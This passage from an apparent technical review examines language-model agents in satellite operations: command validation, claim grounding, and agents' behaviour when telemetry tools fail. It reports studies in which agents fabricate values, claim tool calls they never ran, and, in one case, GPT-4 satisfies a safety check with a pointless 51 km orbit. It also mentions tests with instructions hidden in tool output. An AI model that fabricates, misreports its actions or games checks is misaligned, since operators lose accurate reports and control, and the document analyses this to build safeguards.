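The software first checks each command against the survey's strict descriptions of permitted inputs. It then runs the sequence in a digital twin, a simulation of the actual satellite. If the simulated satellite overheats or leaves its permitted path, the simulator returns an error and the language model revises its proposal.

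Engineers assign each command a safety class in advance, and the class determines who authorises it. For example, flight software might approve taking an extra temperature reading or switching off a camera, while an operator would have to approve disconnecting a battery or firing a thruster. The language model cannot set or change a command's class, so it cannot bypass the operator by describing a dangerous command as routine.

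In the German simulation, software would run the check on the agent's proposal to turn off switch 3 before the operator saw it. The software would confirm that switch 3 exists and does not supply the radio or the flight computer, then simulate the next few orbits with the switch off. The operator would receive the proposal only if it passed.

This blocks commands that do not exist, values outside the permitted range, and manoeuvres that would overheat the satellite, if the simulation is accurate. It should also be more dependable than the plan in *PHOENIX*, where other language models validate and approve each command, because models of the same kind may well make the same mistakes.

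The survey presents the scheme as a design and gives no test results for it. The closest evidence comes from *SatMend* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses language-model agents to repair faulty software on satellites. The agents work on the ground and must decide whether an alarm comes from a code error, a bad state that a restart or restored settings would fix, or another program that the affected one relies on. They then write a repair or choose a recovery action.

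A code repair must pass automatic tests before it is sent, and it must match the version of the software on that satellite. A program on board installs the repair and checks that the repaired application works, and the result goes back to the agents at the next opportunity. Because this program is independent of the faulty applications, it can repair them even after they stop working.

The order of repairs matters, because commands reach most of the satellites through one of their number, called the gateway. For every other satellite,

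reachable = line of sight × gateway working

where each term on the right is 1 or 0. If the gateway's forwarding software has failed, nothing gets through to the others, so the agents need to repair it first. SatMend also sends each repair as soon as it passes its tests, while work continues on the rest, so as not to waste the limited contact time.

In a software testbed with 16 to 64 satellites, SatMend restored 192 of 224 faulty applications within 600 seconds, while the next-best repair system restored 124. This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent can repair faults without a person approving each step, although the constellation was simulated and 32 applications were still faulty at the deadline.

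It is unclear how far the result applies to hardware. Engineers can test a software repair by running the satellite's software on the ground with the same inputs. But they can only simulate a battery that has been in orbit for six years, and the simulation may no longer match a faulty battery.

### What the checks cannot catch

A command can pass every check and still be wrong because the diagnosis behind it was wrong. Suppose a satellite's equipment uses 120 W and its panels are producing 80 W instead of their normal 160 W. The model diagnoses a permanent loss of half the panels' output and proposes switching off a 50 W camera. The digital twin simulates the command with the panels at 80 W. The remaining equipment needs 70 W, leaving 10 W to charge the battery, so the command passes.

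But suppose the panels are healthy and the satellite is slowly turning away from the Sun. The panels' output keeps falling and reaches 40 W within the hour. The equipment still needs 70 W, so the battery has to supply the other 30 W and will eventually run flat. The command was valid, and the simulation correctly calculated what would happen if the model's diagnosis were right. But the satellite needed a command to turn it back towards the Sun, and checking the camera command could not have produced one.

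An operator might notice the mistake, but a confirmation button doesn't guarantee that. Engineers could also run the simulation with each plausible fault, not just the one the model chose. In this example, the simulation of a turning satellite would show the battery draining even with the camera off. Engineers could also compare the telemetry after the command with the simulation's prediction. If the battery kept discharging when it should have been gaining 10 W, that would be a clear sign that something else was wrong.

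Checks can also let through commands that are safe but pointless. On the impossible sampling mission in Maranto's experiment, conventional software stopped GPT-4 from planning any manoeuvre that would take the probe below 50 km. In one run, GPT-4 responded by lowering the orbit to 51 km. The software allowed this, and the probe used propellant without getting any closer to being able to land. Sending a model error messages until its proposal passes may encourage this behaviour, because the model can satisfy the check without solving the problem.

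The scheme also gives up some of the speed that was the reason for letting a model act. *Satellite Intelligence* warns that one bad decision, such as a flawed manoeuvre to avoid a collision, could destroy a satellite. Engineers would therefore probably require an operator's approval for such manoeuvres, even though collision warnings are among the most urgent. Switching off a camera is better suited to automatic approval. If the diagnosis is wrong, the satellite loses a few hours of pictures before an operator can switch the camera back on at the next contact.

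## Do the answers stay within what the tools returned?

All the designs described so far depend on how closely the model's answers follow the results it received. Engineers can measure this by counting claims.

### Counting supported claims

A checkable claim is a statement that someone could compare with a tool result or a document. The support rate is

support rate = supported claims / checkable claims

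Suppose a power-system detector returns one interval (07:42 to 07:45), one parameter (BatteryVoltage1) and one score (0.06 V). The model's answer repeats all three, then adds that a weak cell caused the dip and that all other subsystems are nominal. The detector's output supports only the first three of these five claims, so the support rate is 60%.

The formula gives every claim the same weight, although the two unsupported ones probably matter most to an operator. Adding supported claims also inflates the rate. If the model correctly quoted five more voltage readings, the rate would rise to 8/10 (80%) with both unsupported claims still in the answer. Engineers should therefore also count how many answers contain no unsupported claims.

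Omissions don't lower the support rate either. If the detector had returned two intervals and the model mentioned only one, every claim in the answer could still be supported, so completeness needs a separate measure.

### A faithful answer can be wrong

A grounded answer matches the tool results, but those results may be wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 telemetry windows are anomalous, and a detector flags 80% of the anomalous windows and 1% of the normal ones. It catches 8 real anomalies and raises about 10 false alarms (1% of 990). If the model reports all 18 flagged windows as anomalies, its answer is grounded, but more than half of the reported anomalies are false.

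Saying "the detector flagged this window" instead of "this window contains an anomaly" helps a little, because the first statement is true even when the alarm is false. An unsupported claim can also be true. The battery may have a weak cell, for example, but the operator cannot learn that from a detector that returned only a time, a channel and a score.

A tool can also rely on information that a language model got wrong earlier. In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025) used GPT-4 to turn a description of a nuclear plant's emergency feedwater system into a knowledge graph. An agent then answered questions with tools that trace faults through the graph. In five attempts at building the graph, an average of about 5 of the 105 elements were invented or misrepresented the system.

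Some of those elements were the AND and OR gates that define which parts must work together. In the researchers' example, all three water tanks have to work. If the model had written OR instead of AND, the tool would have reported that losing one tank was harmless, and an answer repeating this would have been wrong despite being grounded in the tool's output. Marandi and colleagues therefore want experts to review the graph.

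They also tested the agent with 60 questions in each of five runs. When it correctly identified the kind of question, it gave the tools valid inputs or wrote a correct database query 96% to 100% of the time. They did not score whether the t_ool results supported the final answers, so a valid input or correct query may still have led to a bad summary.

### Four kinds of unsupported claim

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent errors, sorts them into five types by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents. This helps engineers find the source of a problem. An operator sees only the answer, so sorting unsupported claims by what is wrong with them is more practical.

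An invented value is a reading, time or identifier that no tool returned. EUMETSAT's assistant Fiona made up a parameter value after failing to retrieve it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes how a model that receives an unusable result may report the problem or give a value anyway.

An invented cause, such as the weak cell, is harder to notice because it usually sounds plausible and is sometimes right. Operators can't check it against the detector's output, which contains nothing about causes.

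Some claims go beyond what the tool covers, such as the statement that all other subsystems are nominal. In *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era*, the unaided model produced a similar claim, that attitude control was working properly, although the rig had no attitude control. Software can catch these claims only if it has a record of which channels and period each tool examined.

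Finally, a model may claim that it ran a tool when it did not. Lin and colleagues class this as an execution hallucination. It can be especially harmful in fault diagnosis. If the model falsely reports that it searched the command log and found nothing, the operator may rule out a commanded change as the cause when nobody has checked for one.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often agents reported tool results without calling any tool, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Across thirteen agents, the rate ranged from 0% to 42.5% of runs. It was 0% for GPT-4o and 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are minimum figures, because the rule used to identify such answers missed about a third of the cases that a judge model found.

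The surrounding software was part of the problem. It executed no tool call in 469 runs of the commercial models. In 462 of these, the model wrote its request and final answer together, and the software accepted the answer without executing the request. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. Because of this fault and the age of the models, the rates are weak evidence of how a well-built system would perform today. The fault is easy to fix by stopping the model as soon as it writes a request and resuming it when the result is available.

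### Measurements from a simulated chemical plant

Chemical plant operators, like spacecraft operators, watch many sensors and interpret alarms. In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, Liang and Sin (2026) tested ten language models on simulated data from a chemical plant, with 52 variables and 21 types of fault. Each model could call a neural network that estimates the probability of each fault, or an ensemble that combines the predictions of several networks.

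The language models had to report the single network's top fault if the network gave it a probability of at least 0.95. Otherwise they had to call the ensemble and tell the operator about the alternatives. The test had 100 questions, half of them about samples with high uncertainty.

Liang and Sin scored three things:

- Diagnostic accuracy was 1 if the model's main diagnosis was right, 0.5 if it mentioned the true fault only as an alternative, and 0 otherwise.
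- Tool adherence measured whether the model called the tool that the rule required.
- Report quality was a mark from 1 to 5 for clarity and usefulness to an operator.

They concluded that reliable tool calling and handling of uncertainty mattered more than a model's size. GPT-4o mini did about as well as GPT-4o, while Qwen3-235B did poorly despite its 235 billion parameters. The models differed in much more than size, so the test cannot isolate the effect of size, but the results are still a good reason not to choose a model by size alone.

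Accuracy never rose above about 0.83, even for models that always called the right tool. Liang and Sin attribute this limit to the diagnostic tools, and the ensemble was right only 73.67% of the time on difficult faults. The 0.83 also overstates how often the models were right, because a diagnosis that gave the true fault only as an alternative earned half marks. For example, 70 correct diagnoses and 26 half marks out of 100 would give the same score.

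In one published answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash named fault 15 with a confidence of about 30%, then listed fault 21 at 29.17% and fault 9 at 11.84%. The answer received full marks for quality but only 0.5 for accuracy, because its main diagnosis was wrong. The model was right to pass on the uncertainty, but an engineer who looked only at the quality score would not have known that the diagnosis was wrong.

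None of the three scores measures how often the tools' output supports the model's answers. Tool adherence measures which tool the model called, and a model could call the right one and then give a cause that the tool didn't return.

### Industrial maintenance and spacecraft design

Tests on industrial equipment suggest what can go wrong in longer tasks. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and Vaculin, 2025) contains more than 140 questions about maintaining machinery. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), the best of seven models completed at most about 65% of the tasks, which concerned data-centre cooling and ventilation equipment. Among other failures, models fabricated sensor readings, invented equipment identifiers and miscounted events. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer* attributes many of these failures to asking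 a language model to count and combine records, which a database can do reliably.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, did better on a different test. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets 99 tasks on equipment such as engines, bearings and lithium-ion batteries, and provides 39 tools that run published algorithms. The model solved 80.8% of the tasks with the specialised tools and 25% without them. On the 24 battery tasks, its success rate on questions phrased as an operator might ask them fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the researchers gave it the evidence as retrieved text instead of letting it call the tools.

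These results support giving calculations to conventional software, but they do not measure how often the answers contained unsupported claims. Li and colleagues also warn that some reference answers come from the same algorithms the tools use. On those tasks, a high score partly measures agreement with the tools, which could be wrong about a real battery.

The closest test from the space industry concerns design, not operations. García Alarcia and Golkar (2024), in *A computation engine for numerical system requirements generation*, built an assistant that takes its numbers from coded functions. One question asked how much data a small satellite must store per orbit if its payload produces 1.6 gigabits per second for 20% of a 94.47-minute orbit. The calculation is

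storage = 1.6 × 0.20 × 94.47 × 60 / 8 ≈ 226.7 gigabytes

and a function will give the same result every time. The researchers gave the functions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared it with the stronger GPT-4o without them. The weaker model had smaller errors on almost all of the 15 questions.

Another question is about the satellite's total mass. The assistant should answer 5.91 kg, which the researchers mark as "partial knowledge". This is the sum of the parts entered so far, but earlier in the conversation the user had given the satellite's mass as 12 kg. A model that reported 5.91 kg as the mass of the whole satellite would give the correct sum but misdescribe what it covers.

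### Filling in the numbers by template

The simplest way to prevent invented values is to have the model write a placeholder, such as `{largest_residual}`, which conventional software replaces with the value from the detector's output, such as 0.06 V. The software can then reject any measurement that the model types itself.

The model in García Alarcia and Golkar's assistant copies each returned number into a sentence itself. Copying a single value is usually easy, but long lists can lead to errors. In Li and colleagues' tests, Mistral Medium truncated lists of 100 numbers that it had to pass to a tool, and it solved none of the five tasks on predicting remaining life. Software could avoid this by storing the list and letting the model refer to it by name.

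A template cannot prevent the model from choosing the wrong placeholder, such as the average residual instead of the largest. It also doesn't constrain the words around the numbers. In the battery example, it would protect the three claims that were already right but leave in the claims about the weak cell and the healthy subsystems. A fixed form without free text would remove those claims, but the operator would get little more than the detector's output.

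### Linking each claim to a tool result

Another approach lets the model write freely but requires evidence for each claim. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that does this for personal assistants. The software that runs the tools creates a signed receipt for every call, with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output. The model cannot forge a receipt because it has no access to the signing key.

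The model then labels each claim, for example as a direct result, an inference or a statement that nothing was found, and cites a receipt. The software looks up the receipt and compares it with the claim. In the battery answer, the software could confirm the interval, the parameter and the score. The model should label the claim about the weak cell as an inference, and it would have no receipt to cite for the claim about the other subsystems.

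Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 answers, 1,200 of which contained an error that Basu had deliberately added.

| Error added to the answer | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A source that the model never opened | 78.4% |

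Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the test contained equal numbers of each type of error, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, which is about 87%. The errors were also artificial. Basu acknowledges that a model's own mistakes may be more subtle, so the rate in practice could be lower.

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free answers. When errors are rare, even this rate can make many of its warnings false, as happens with detectors of rare anomalies. If 50 of 1,000 answers contained errors, NabaOS would catch about 45 of them at Basu's overall detection rate and wrongly flag 38 of the other 950, so nearly half of its warnings would be false.

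Responses that NabaOS marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, but that rate depends on the tools being right almost every time, because receipts cannot show whether a tool's output is true. Ten of the alarms from the detector that raised 18 were false, and responses reporting them could still be marked "Fully Verified".

### Checking the claims with code

Gurram wrote a more thorough checker, also in conventional code. It checks that the right tools ran with the right arguments, that any change the agent reports really happened, and that every value in the answer matches the tool results. It also accepts averages, ranges and unit conversions calculated from those results, so an answer could give the mean of several voltage readings even if no tool returned that number.

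On the same 306 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash, word matching scored 63.4% of the answers as correct, while Gurram's checker passed 5.6%. The model had usually named the right city or event without running a tool, which was enough for a word match.

The checker also did better than three human annotators who had not seen the tool results. It disagreed with the majority of them on 18 answers. Gurram compared these answers with the tool results, which supported the checker in 16 cases and the annotators in none; two cases were unclear. The annotators had seen only a short description of each task, so they could not recognise a plausible but invented result. An operator who sees an answer without the tool results would have much the same difficulty.

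This checker would be hard to use in a live control room. Gurram generated the test questions from templates, so the code could work out which tool calls each one required. When an operator types a question freely, there is no template to establish for certain that they meant, for example, battery 1. The checker can then confirm that the answer matches the call the model made, but not that the model made the right call.

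In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), code-based checks caught fabrications that a single judgment by a language model missed. But the checks missed most claims built on incomplete data, because those claims matched what the agent had received. Code is also much better at comparing numbers than at deciding whether a detector's output supports a proposed cause.

### Declining to answer

Software that finds an unsupported claim can withhold the answer. This is called abstention, and it always reduces the number of wrong answers that users see, simply because they see fewer answers. A fair test compares it with withholding the same share at random:

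wrong answers shown at random = original share wrong × share of questions answered

Gurram tested a monitor that withheld an answer after two tool errors or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. With GPT-4o mini, it withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same share of answers at random would have reduced it to 0.558 × 0.665, or 37.1%, so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from withholding wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

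Even this small advantage disappeared when Gurram replaced the word matching behind those figures with the stricter checker. Of the 186 answers the monitor withheld, about 100 would have been wrong, whereas withholding the same number at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. This was partly because the monitor mistook the numbers in lists and dates for invented values. A better monitor might do well, but these results are a reason not to judge one only by how much errors fall.

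Withholding a whole answer also seems unnecessary when only part of it lacks support. In the battery example, the software could remove the cause and the statement about the other subsystems but keep the detector's three results. The operator would still learn when the voltage departed from its predicted value, which is what they need to begin investigating.

### A second model as judge

A second language model can check claims that are hard to check with code, such as whether a manual supports a proposed cause. AISHGO's incident assistant already does this with retrieved documents. But researchers often also use judge models to score their systems, and the reliability of these models varies a lot.

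Gurram compared judge models with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. Changing only the wording of the prompt could shift a single judge's kappa by as much as 0.39.

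An unreliable judge can also hide the effect of a serious mistake. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester, and ran the same tasks with and without the change. The share of answers that the code-based checker marked wrong rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The share that a panel of three judge models marked wrong rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

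Like the human annotators, the judges were at a disadvantage because they saw a description of the task instead of the tool results. Liang and Sin gave their judge the tool calls and the true fault, which should make judging much easier. An operator's judge model could also have the tool calls, but nobody knows the true fault during the investigation.

A judge model may also lack specialist knowledge. Li and colleagues asked one to rate their maintenance tasks for qualities such as realism and difficulty. Its agreement score was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between human experts. The judge was rating tasks rather than answers, but a judge that misunderstands the equipment could easily accept a bad explanation. It may also find a weak cell a plausible explanation for the same reason the first model did. Code should therefore check the values and tool calls, and the judge should assess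 only the claims that code cannot check.

### Displayed reasoning as evidence

Some interfaces also show the model's reasoning, which can make an answer seem easier to verify. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues asked language models to find faults in a simulated heating and cooling system and explain their decisions (*Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*). In one case, the system was working normally, but the model pointed to an airflow of 1000, a compressor power of 4.43 and a cooling output of 9.29 and concluded that a sensor malfunction or operational fault was likely.

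The explanation is fluent and full of figures, but it describes the airflow of 1000 as well above a previous maximum that it also gives as 1000. The readings did not establish that a sensor was faulty. The researchers note that an expert would know high airflow is normal when cooling demand is high.

An explanation can also be weak even when the verdict is right. In one correct detection, the model cited a rise in the outdoor temperature to 21.98 °C, which no fault in the equipment could have caused. The best set-ups had a precision of 0.73, a recall of 0.99 and an overall accuracy of 0.73. A program that flagged every window would get nearly the same scores. If a model can produce a detailed explanation for almost any window, an explanation is little evidence of a fault.

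Lee and colleagues still value the explanations because operators can use them to find recurring mistakes and improve the prompts. This seems right. In the German Aerospace Center's demonstration, for instance, the mention of a simulated fault was a useful sign that something was wrong with the example. But a sensible explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way, because it generates both as text.

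Engineers can test an explanation by changing the evidence it cites. Suppose the model attributes the battery dip to a heater command at 07:41. They could delete that command from a copy of the log and repeat the question several times, since answers vary between runs. If the model still attributes the dip to the heater, the command log was probably not the reason for its answer. The record of tool calls is more dependable than the model's explanation, because conventional software writes it as each call runs. It can show whether the model searched the log and what the search returned.

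## What does the model do when a tool fails?

Even an accurate record of tool calls can mislead an operator. If the record shows that the model searched the command log and found nothing, nobody may have sent a command, or the log may have stopped updating an hour earlier. The empty result looks the same in both cases, so the model has to work out which one happened before it answers.

### How a telemetry tool can fail

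A tool-execution error is a tool call that is malformed, fails to run, or returns missing, stale or wrong data. If it produces no error message, so that the result looks normal, it is a silent failure. A tool that queries battery telemetry can fail in at least six ways:

| Failure | Example | Error message? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The archive does not respond in time | Usually |
| Malformed call | The model leaves out the end time | Usually |
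| Truncated series | The operator needs three hours of readings and the tool returns one | Often none |
| Wrong time range | The tool treats 06:00 as local time, but the archive uses universal time | None |
| Stale value | The latest voltage is an hour old | Often none |
| Ambiguous empty result | The detector returns no flags because it had no data | Often none |

The tool's design largely determines whether a failure produces an error message. By default, Yamcs can return the latest cached value when a program requests a parameter. If the program requests a new value instead, Yamcs waits up to ten seconds and then returns "no or partial data", so even a timeout may not look like an error.

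The *trek_user_api.h File Reference* for TReK, NASA's software for working with space station telemetry, lists separate codes for an unknown parameter, a timeout, a parameter with no data yet and a parameter with no new data. It also lists a code for when fewer readings are available than a program requested, but this is "not considered an error". If developers pass on only the codes that count as errors, the language model will get the incomplete series without a warning.

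Telemetry gaps can also be easy to overlook. A query described in Yamcs' *Get Parameter Ranges* lists the periods when a parameter kept the same value. If a heater was on all morning but some telemetry is missing, the list contains two consecutive "on" periods, and the break between them is the only sign of the gap.

In MCP, the protocol SpaceHMchat uses to run detectors, the model can read a tool error, which comes back as a result marked as an error. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* distinguishes this from a protocol error, which the model never sees. The surrounding software has to handle protocol errors.

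*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common each kind of failure is. For the study, a language model classified 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from open-source MCP projects. Among the failures used to design the study's tests, 71% produced an explicit error, 19% returned wrong or malformed content without one, and 10% were delays or hangs. The true share of silent failures is probably higher, because developers can't report failures that nobody notices.

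The researchers then injected faults in these proportions while agents worked on 25 tasks. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished more than 90% of the runs, so a user would usually have received a poor answer rather than a crash. The larger model, with 120 billion parameters, kept no more of its original score than the smaller one, with 20 billion. The test was harsh because about 91% of the faults were permanent.

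### Noticing that something is wrong

Three other studies from 2026 injected one fault at a time, making it easier to see which kinds of fault mislead a model. None used a spacecraft or spacecraft telemetry.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) ran 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel. Three of the four tool faults tested (a timeout, a missing tool and a rejected argument name) produced an error message. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. A judge model then read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

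| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timeout error | 91.6% |
| Missing-tool error | 91.2% |
| Rejected-argument error | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

Agents noticed the three explicit errors at almost the same rate, even though the errors call for different responses. This suggests that the agents were mostly reacting to the error message. The 58.8% detection rate for wrong values may include false alarms that happened to coincide with a fault, because agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked.

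Stale telemetry may be harder to notice than Kraishan's wrong values. A 28 V battery reading changed by at least 20% would be at most 22.4 V or at least 33.6 V, which a simple limit check might catch. A stale reading is a real voltage from the same battery, so it will usually look normal.

Wrong values had little effect on one of Kraishan's measures, which compares the final state of files, accounts and bookings with that of a fault-free run. The states matched in 60.4% of the trials with wrong values. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. But as Kraishan points out, a wrong value that an agent only reads affects its report and not the final state, and an operator who asks about a battery needs that report to be right.

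Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before responding, recovered about as often as similar non-reasoning models from the same families. They noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often.

### Stale values and empty results

In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) looked at stale and empty tool results. Their software records a run with working tools, then repeats it with one tool response changed. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. The best agent, which used DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105, and the weakest, which used Llama 3.3 70B, passed 77.

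Those totals understate the difference between the agents because every agent did well on the 40 security scenarios, such as those with malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. On the other 80 scenarios, DeepSeek passed 68 and Llama passed 39.

The table gives the number of scenarios passed, out of ten, for three of the faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice because Mazumder and Lia tested it with two kinds of agent software.

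| Agent | Timeout | Stale data | Empty result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct tool calls | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 4 | 1 |

An agent passed an empty-result scenario only if it treated the result as missing information, not as a negative finding. A telemetry agent must likewise distinguish "no data" from "no anomaly". GPT-4.1 mini handled every timeout correctly but only one of the ten empty results, so a good score on explicit errors doesn't show that an agent will handle silent ones well.

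In one of the stale-data scenarios, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census. The result included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current. The other two gave a more recent figure of about 1.43 billion. Putting a date in the tool result doesn't guarantee the model will account for it.

These are small samples, and Mazumder and Lia wrote the stale and empty scenarios themselves, so they recommend treating the findings as a hypothesis. But there is similar evidence from Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*. They asked people whether an agent should call a tool again or answer from a result it had retrieved earlier in the conversation. They then measured how often models made the same choice:

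agreement = ½ × (share of needed calls made + share of unneeded calls avoided)

No model reached 65%, even with a timestamp on every message, and guessing would score 50%. These models are at least a year old, but the problem is relevant to control rooms, where a conversation could last a whole shift. A model asked about the battery at 14:00 might answer with a voltage it retrieved at 09:00.

### Partial data and confident answers

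*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* examined what agents tell the user after a fault. The researchers gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, injected nine types of fault, and compared the final answers from 2,100 faulted runs with the truth. Of these answers, 45.6% were correct, 37.1% were honest failures (the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result), and 17.3% were fabrications (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact).

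The outcome varied a lot with the type of fault:

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or degraded data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

For the other four faults, fabrication rates were between 11% and 14%. Agents rarely recovered from a permission error, but they usually admitted that they had failed. Truncated data was far more dangerous because it gave them enough material for a plausible answer. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported 32,000 as the total revenue across all rows, when the true total was 48,750. The same thing could happen if an operator asked for the day's lowest battery voltage and the tool returned only the morning's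 readings, and the answer could still have a perfect support rate.

Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, which suggests that fabrication does not come from running out of options after repeated failures. When a call returned truncated or malformed data, agents usually accepted the result, and in 554 of 609 runs they repeated the call at most once.

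The researchers conclude that the type of fault matters more for fabrication than the model does. This was true of their four agents, but the difference was modest. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the model explained 3.8%. The choice of model still matters for a control room, because fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 19%.

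### A healthy battery from the previous pass

Suppose a satellite transmits a battery reading every ten seconds during each pass over a ground station. The previous pass ran from 06:05 to 06:15, and the current one began at 07:40. At 07:46 the operator asks whether battery 1 has been normal during this pass.

The ground software has stalled and has stored no battery readings from the current pass. The tool's developers had it fall back on the latest readings available, so it runs the detector on the previous pass and returns:

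`{"parameter": "BatteryVoltage1", "latest_value": 28.1, "anomalies": []}`

The model reports that battery 1 is healthy, with a voltage of 28.1 V and no anomalies during this pass, but the battery has drained to 23.5 V. The model cannot detect this because the tool result contains no timestamps and no sign that anything has gone wrong.

A few more fields would expose the error:

| Field | Value | What it means |
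|---|---|---|
| Requested period | 07:40:00 to 07:46:00 | The operator asked about the current pass |
| First and last sample times | 06:05:00 and 06:14:50 | The readings are from the previous pass |
| Sample count | 0 of 36 expected | No readings fall within the requested period |
| Coverage | 0% | The detector checked none of that period |
| Status | No data | The empty list of anomalies is not a finding |

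The sample time has to be the time the satellite took the reading. Yamcs records this separately from the reception time. If a satellite stores its readings and sends them down later, a voltage that arrived a few seconds ago may be an hour old.

Coverage is the share of the requested period for which there is data:

coverage = time with data / time requested

Coverage, the share of the time window that the readings span, can reveal gaps that the sample count does not. Suppose the tool finds 18 of the 36 readings expected over six minutes. They may be every second reading from the whole period, or every reading from the first three minutes. Coverage is roughly 100% in the first case and 50% in the second. In the second case, a fault that began at 07:44 would not appear because the readings had already stopped.

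Developers can calculate most of this from data that mission control software already provides. Yamcs' *Get Parameter Samples* query divides a period into intervals and gives the number of readings in each, where zero means a gap. It also gives each interval's average, minimum and maximum, and the times of its first and last readings. A tool should pass on the minimum and maximum, because an average can hide a short dip. For example, if a day is divided into the default 500 intervals, each lasts almost three minutes, and a 30-second drop of 0.6 V would lower the average for its interval by only about 0.1 V.

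The status field should distinguish at least five outcomes:

- **Anomaly:** the detector flagged something.
- **No anomaly:** the detector ran on enough data and flagged nothing.
- **Partial data:** the detector flagged nothing, but coverage was too low to rule out an anomaly.
- **No data:** there were no readings in the requested period.
- **Failed:** the detector did not finish.

Conventional software should set the status, since a model may overlook an old timestamp, as three agents did with the Indian census. When there is no data, the tool should also leave out the voltage and the list of anomalies. If operators want the last known voltage, the tool can return it under a label such as "last known value, 91 minutes old".

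### Which remedies have been tested

Retrying is the best-supported remedy for timeouts. Mazumder and Lia added software that caught the error and repeated the call before the model saw a result. Llama's score on timeouts rose from 3 to 10 out of 10. Retrying didn't help with stale data, where the score went from 4 to 3, because a stale value produces no error to trigger a retry. Retrying also works only if the problem is temporary. One of SpaceHMchat's 50 detection tasks succeeded on the second attempt, but if a satellite is below the horizon, retrying won't produce a new reading before the next pass.

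A different remedy helped when tools returned empty results. Software that checked the structure of each tool result raised Llama's score from 1 to 4, and all of the remedies combined raised it to 7. With the same combination, its score on stale data stayed at 3.

The evidence on whether prompting helps is mixed. Kraishan told two Claude models to check whether each result was as expected, which made no clear difference. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value lowered the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%. But it didn't help with truncated data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't detect that its data is incomplete has no reason to apply the instruction.

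More specific warnings seem to work better. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a prompt that warned of tool failures and described how to recover from them. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from about 7% to 43% when a tool returned a wrong value once and then worked normally, compared with about 70% when the tools worked throughout. Even with the warning, the nine models' average recovery rate was 37 percentage points lower for silent failures than for explicit ones.

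Letting an agent write out its reasoning also helped in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, where removing this step raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding about reasoning models, but Kraishan compared different models, not the same models with and without the step. An operator interface should probably keep the step, but its developers shouldn't assume that a reasoning model will notice more faults.

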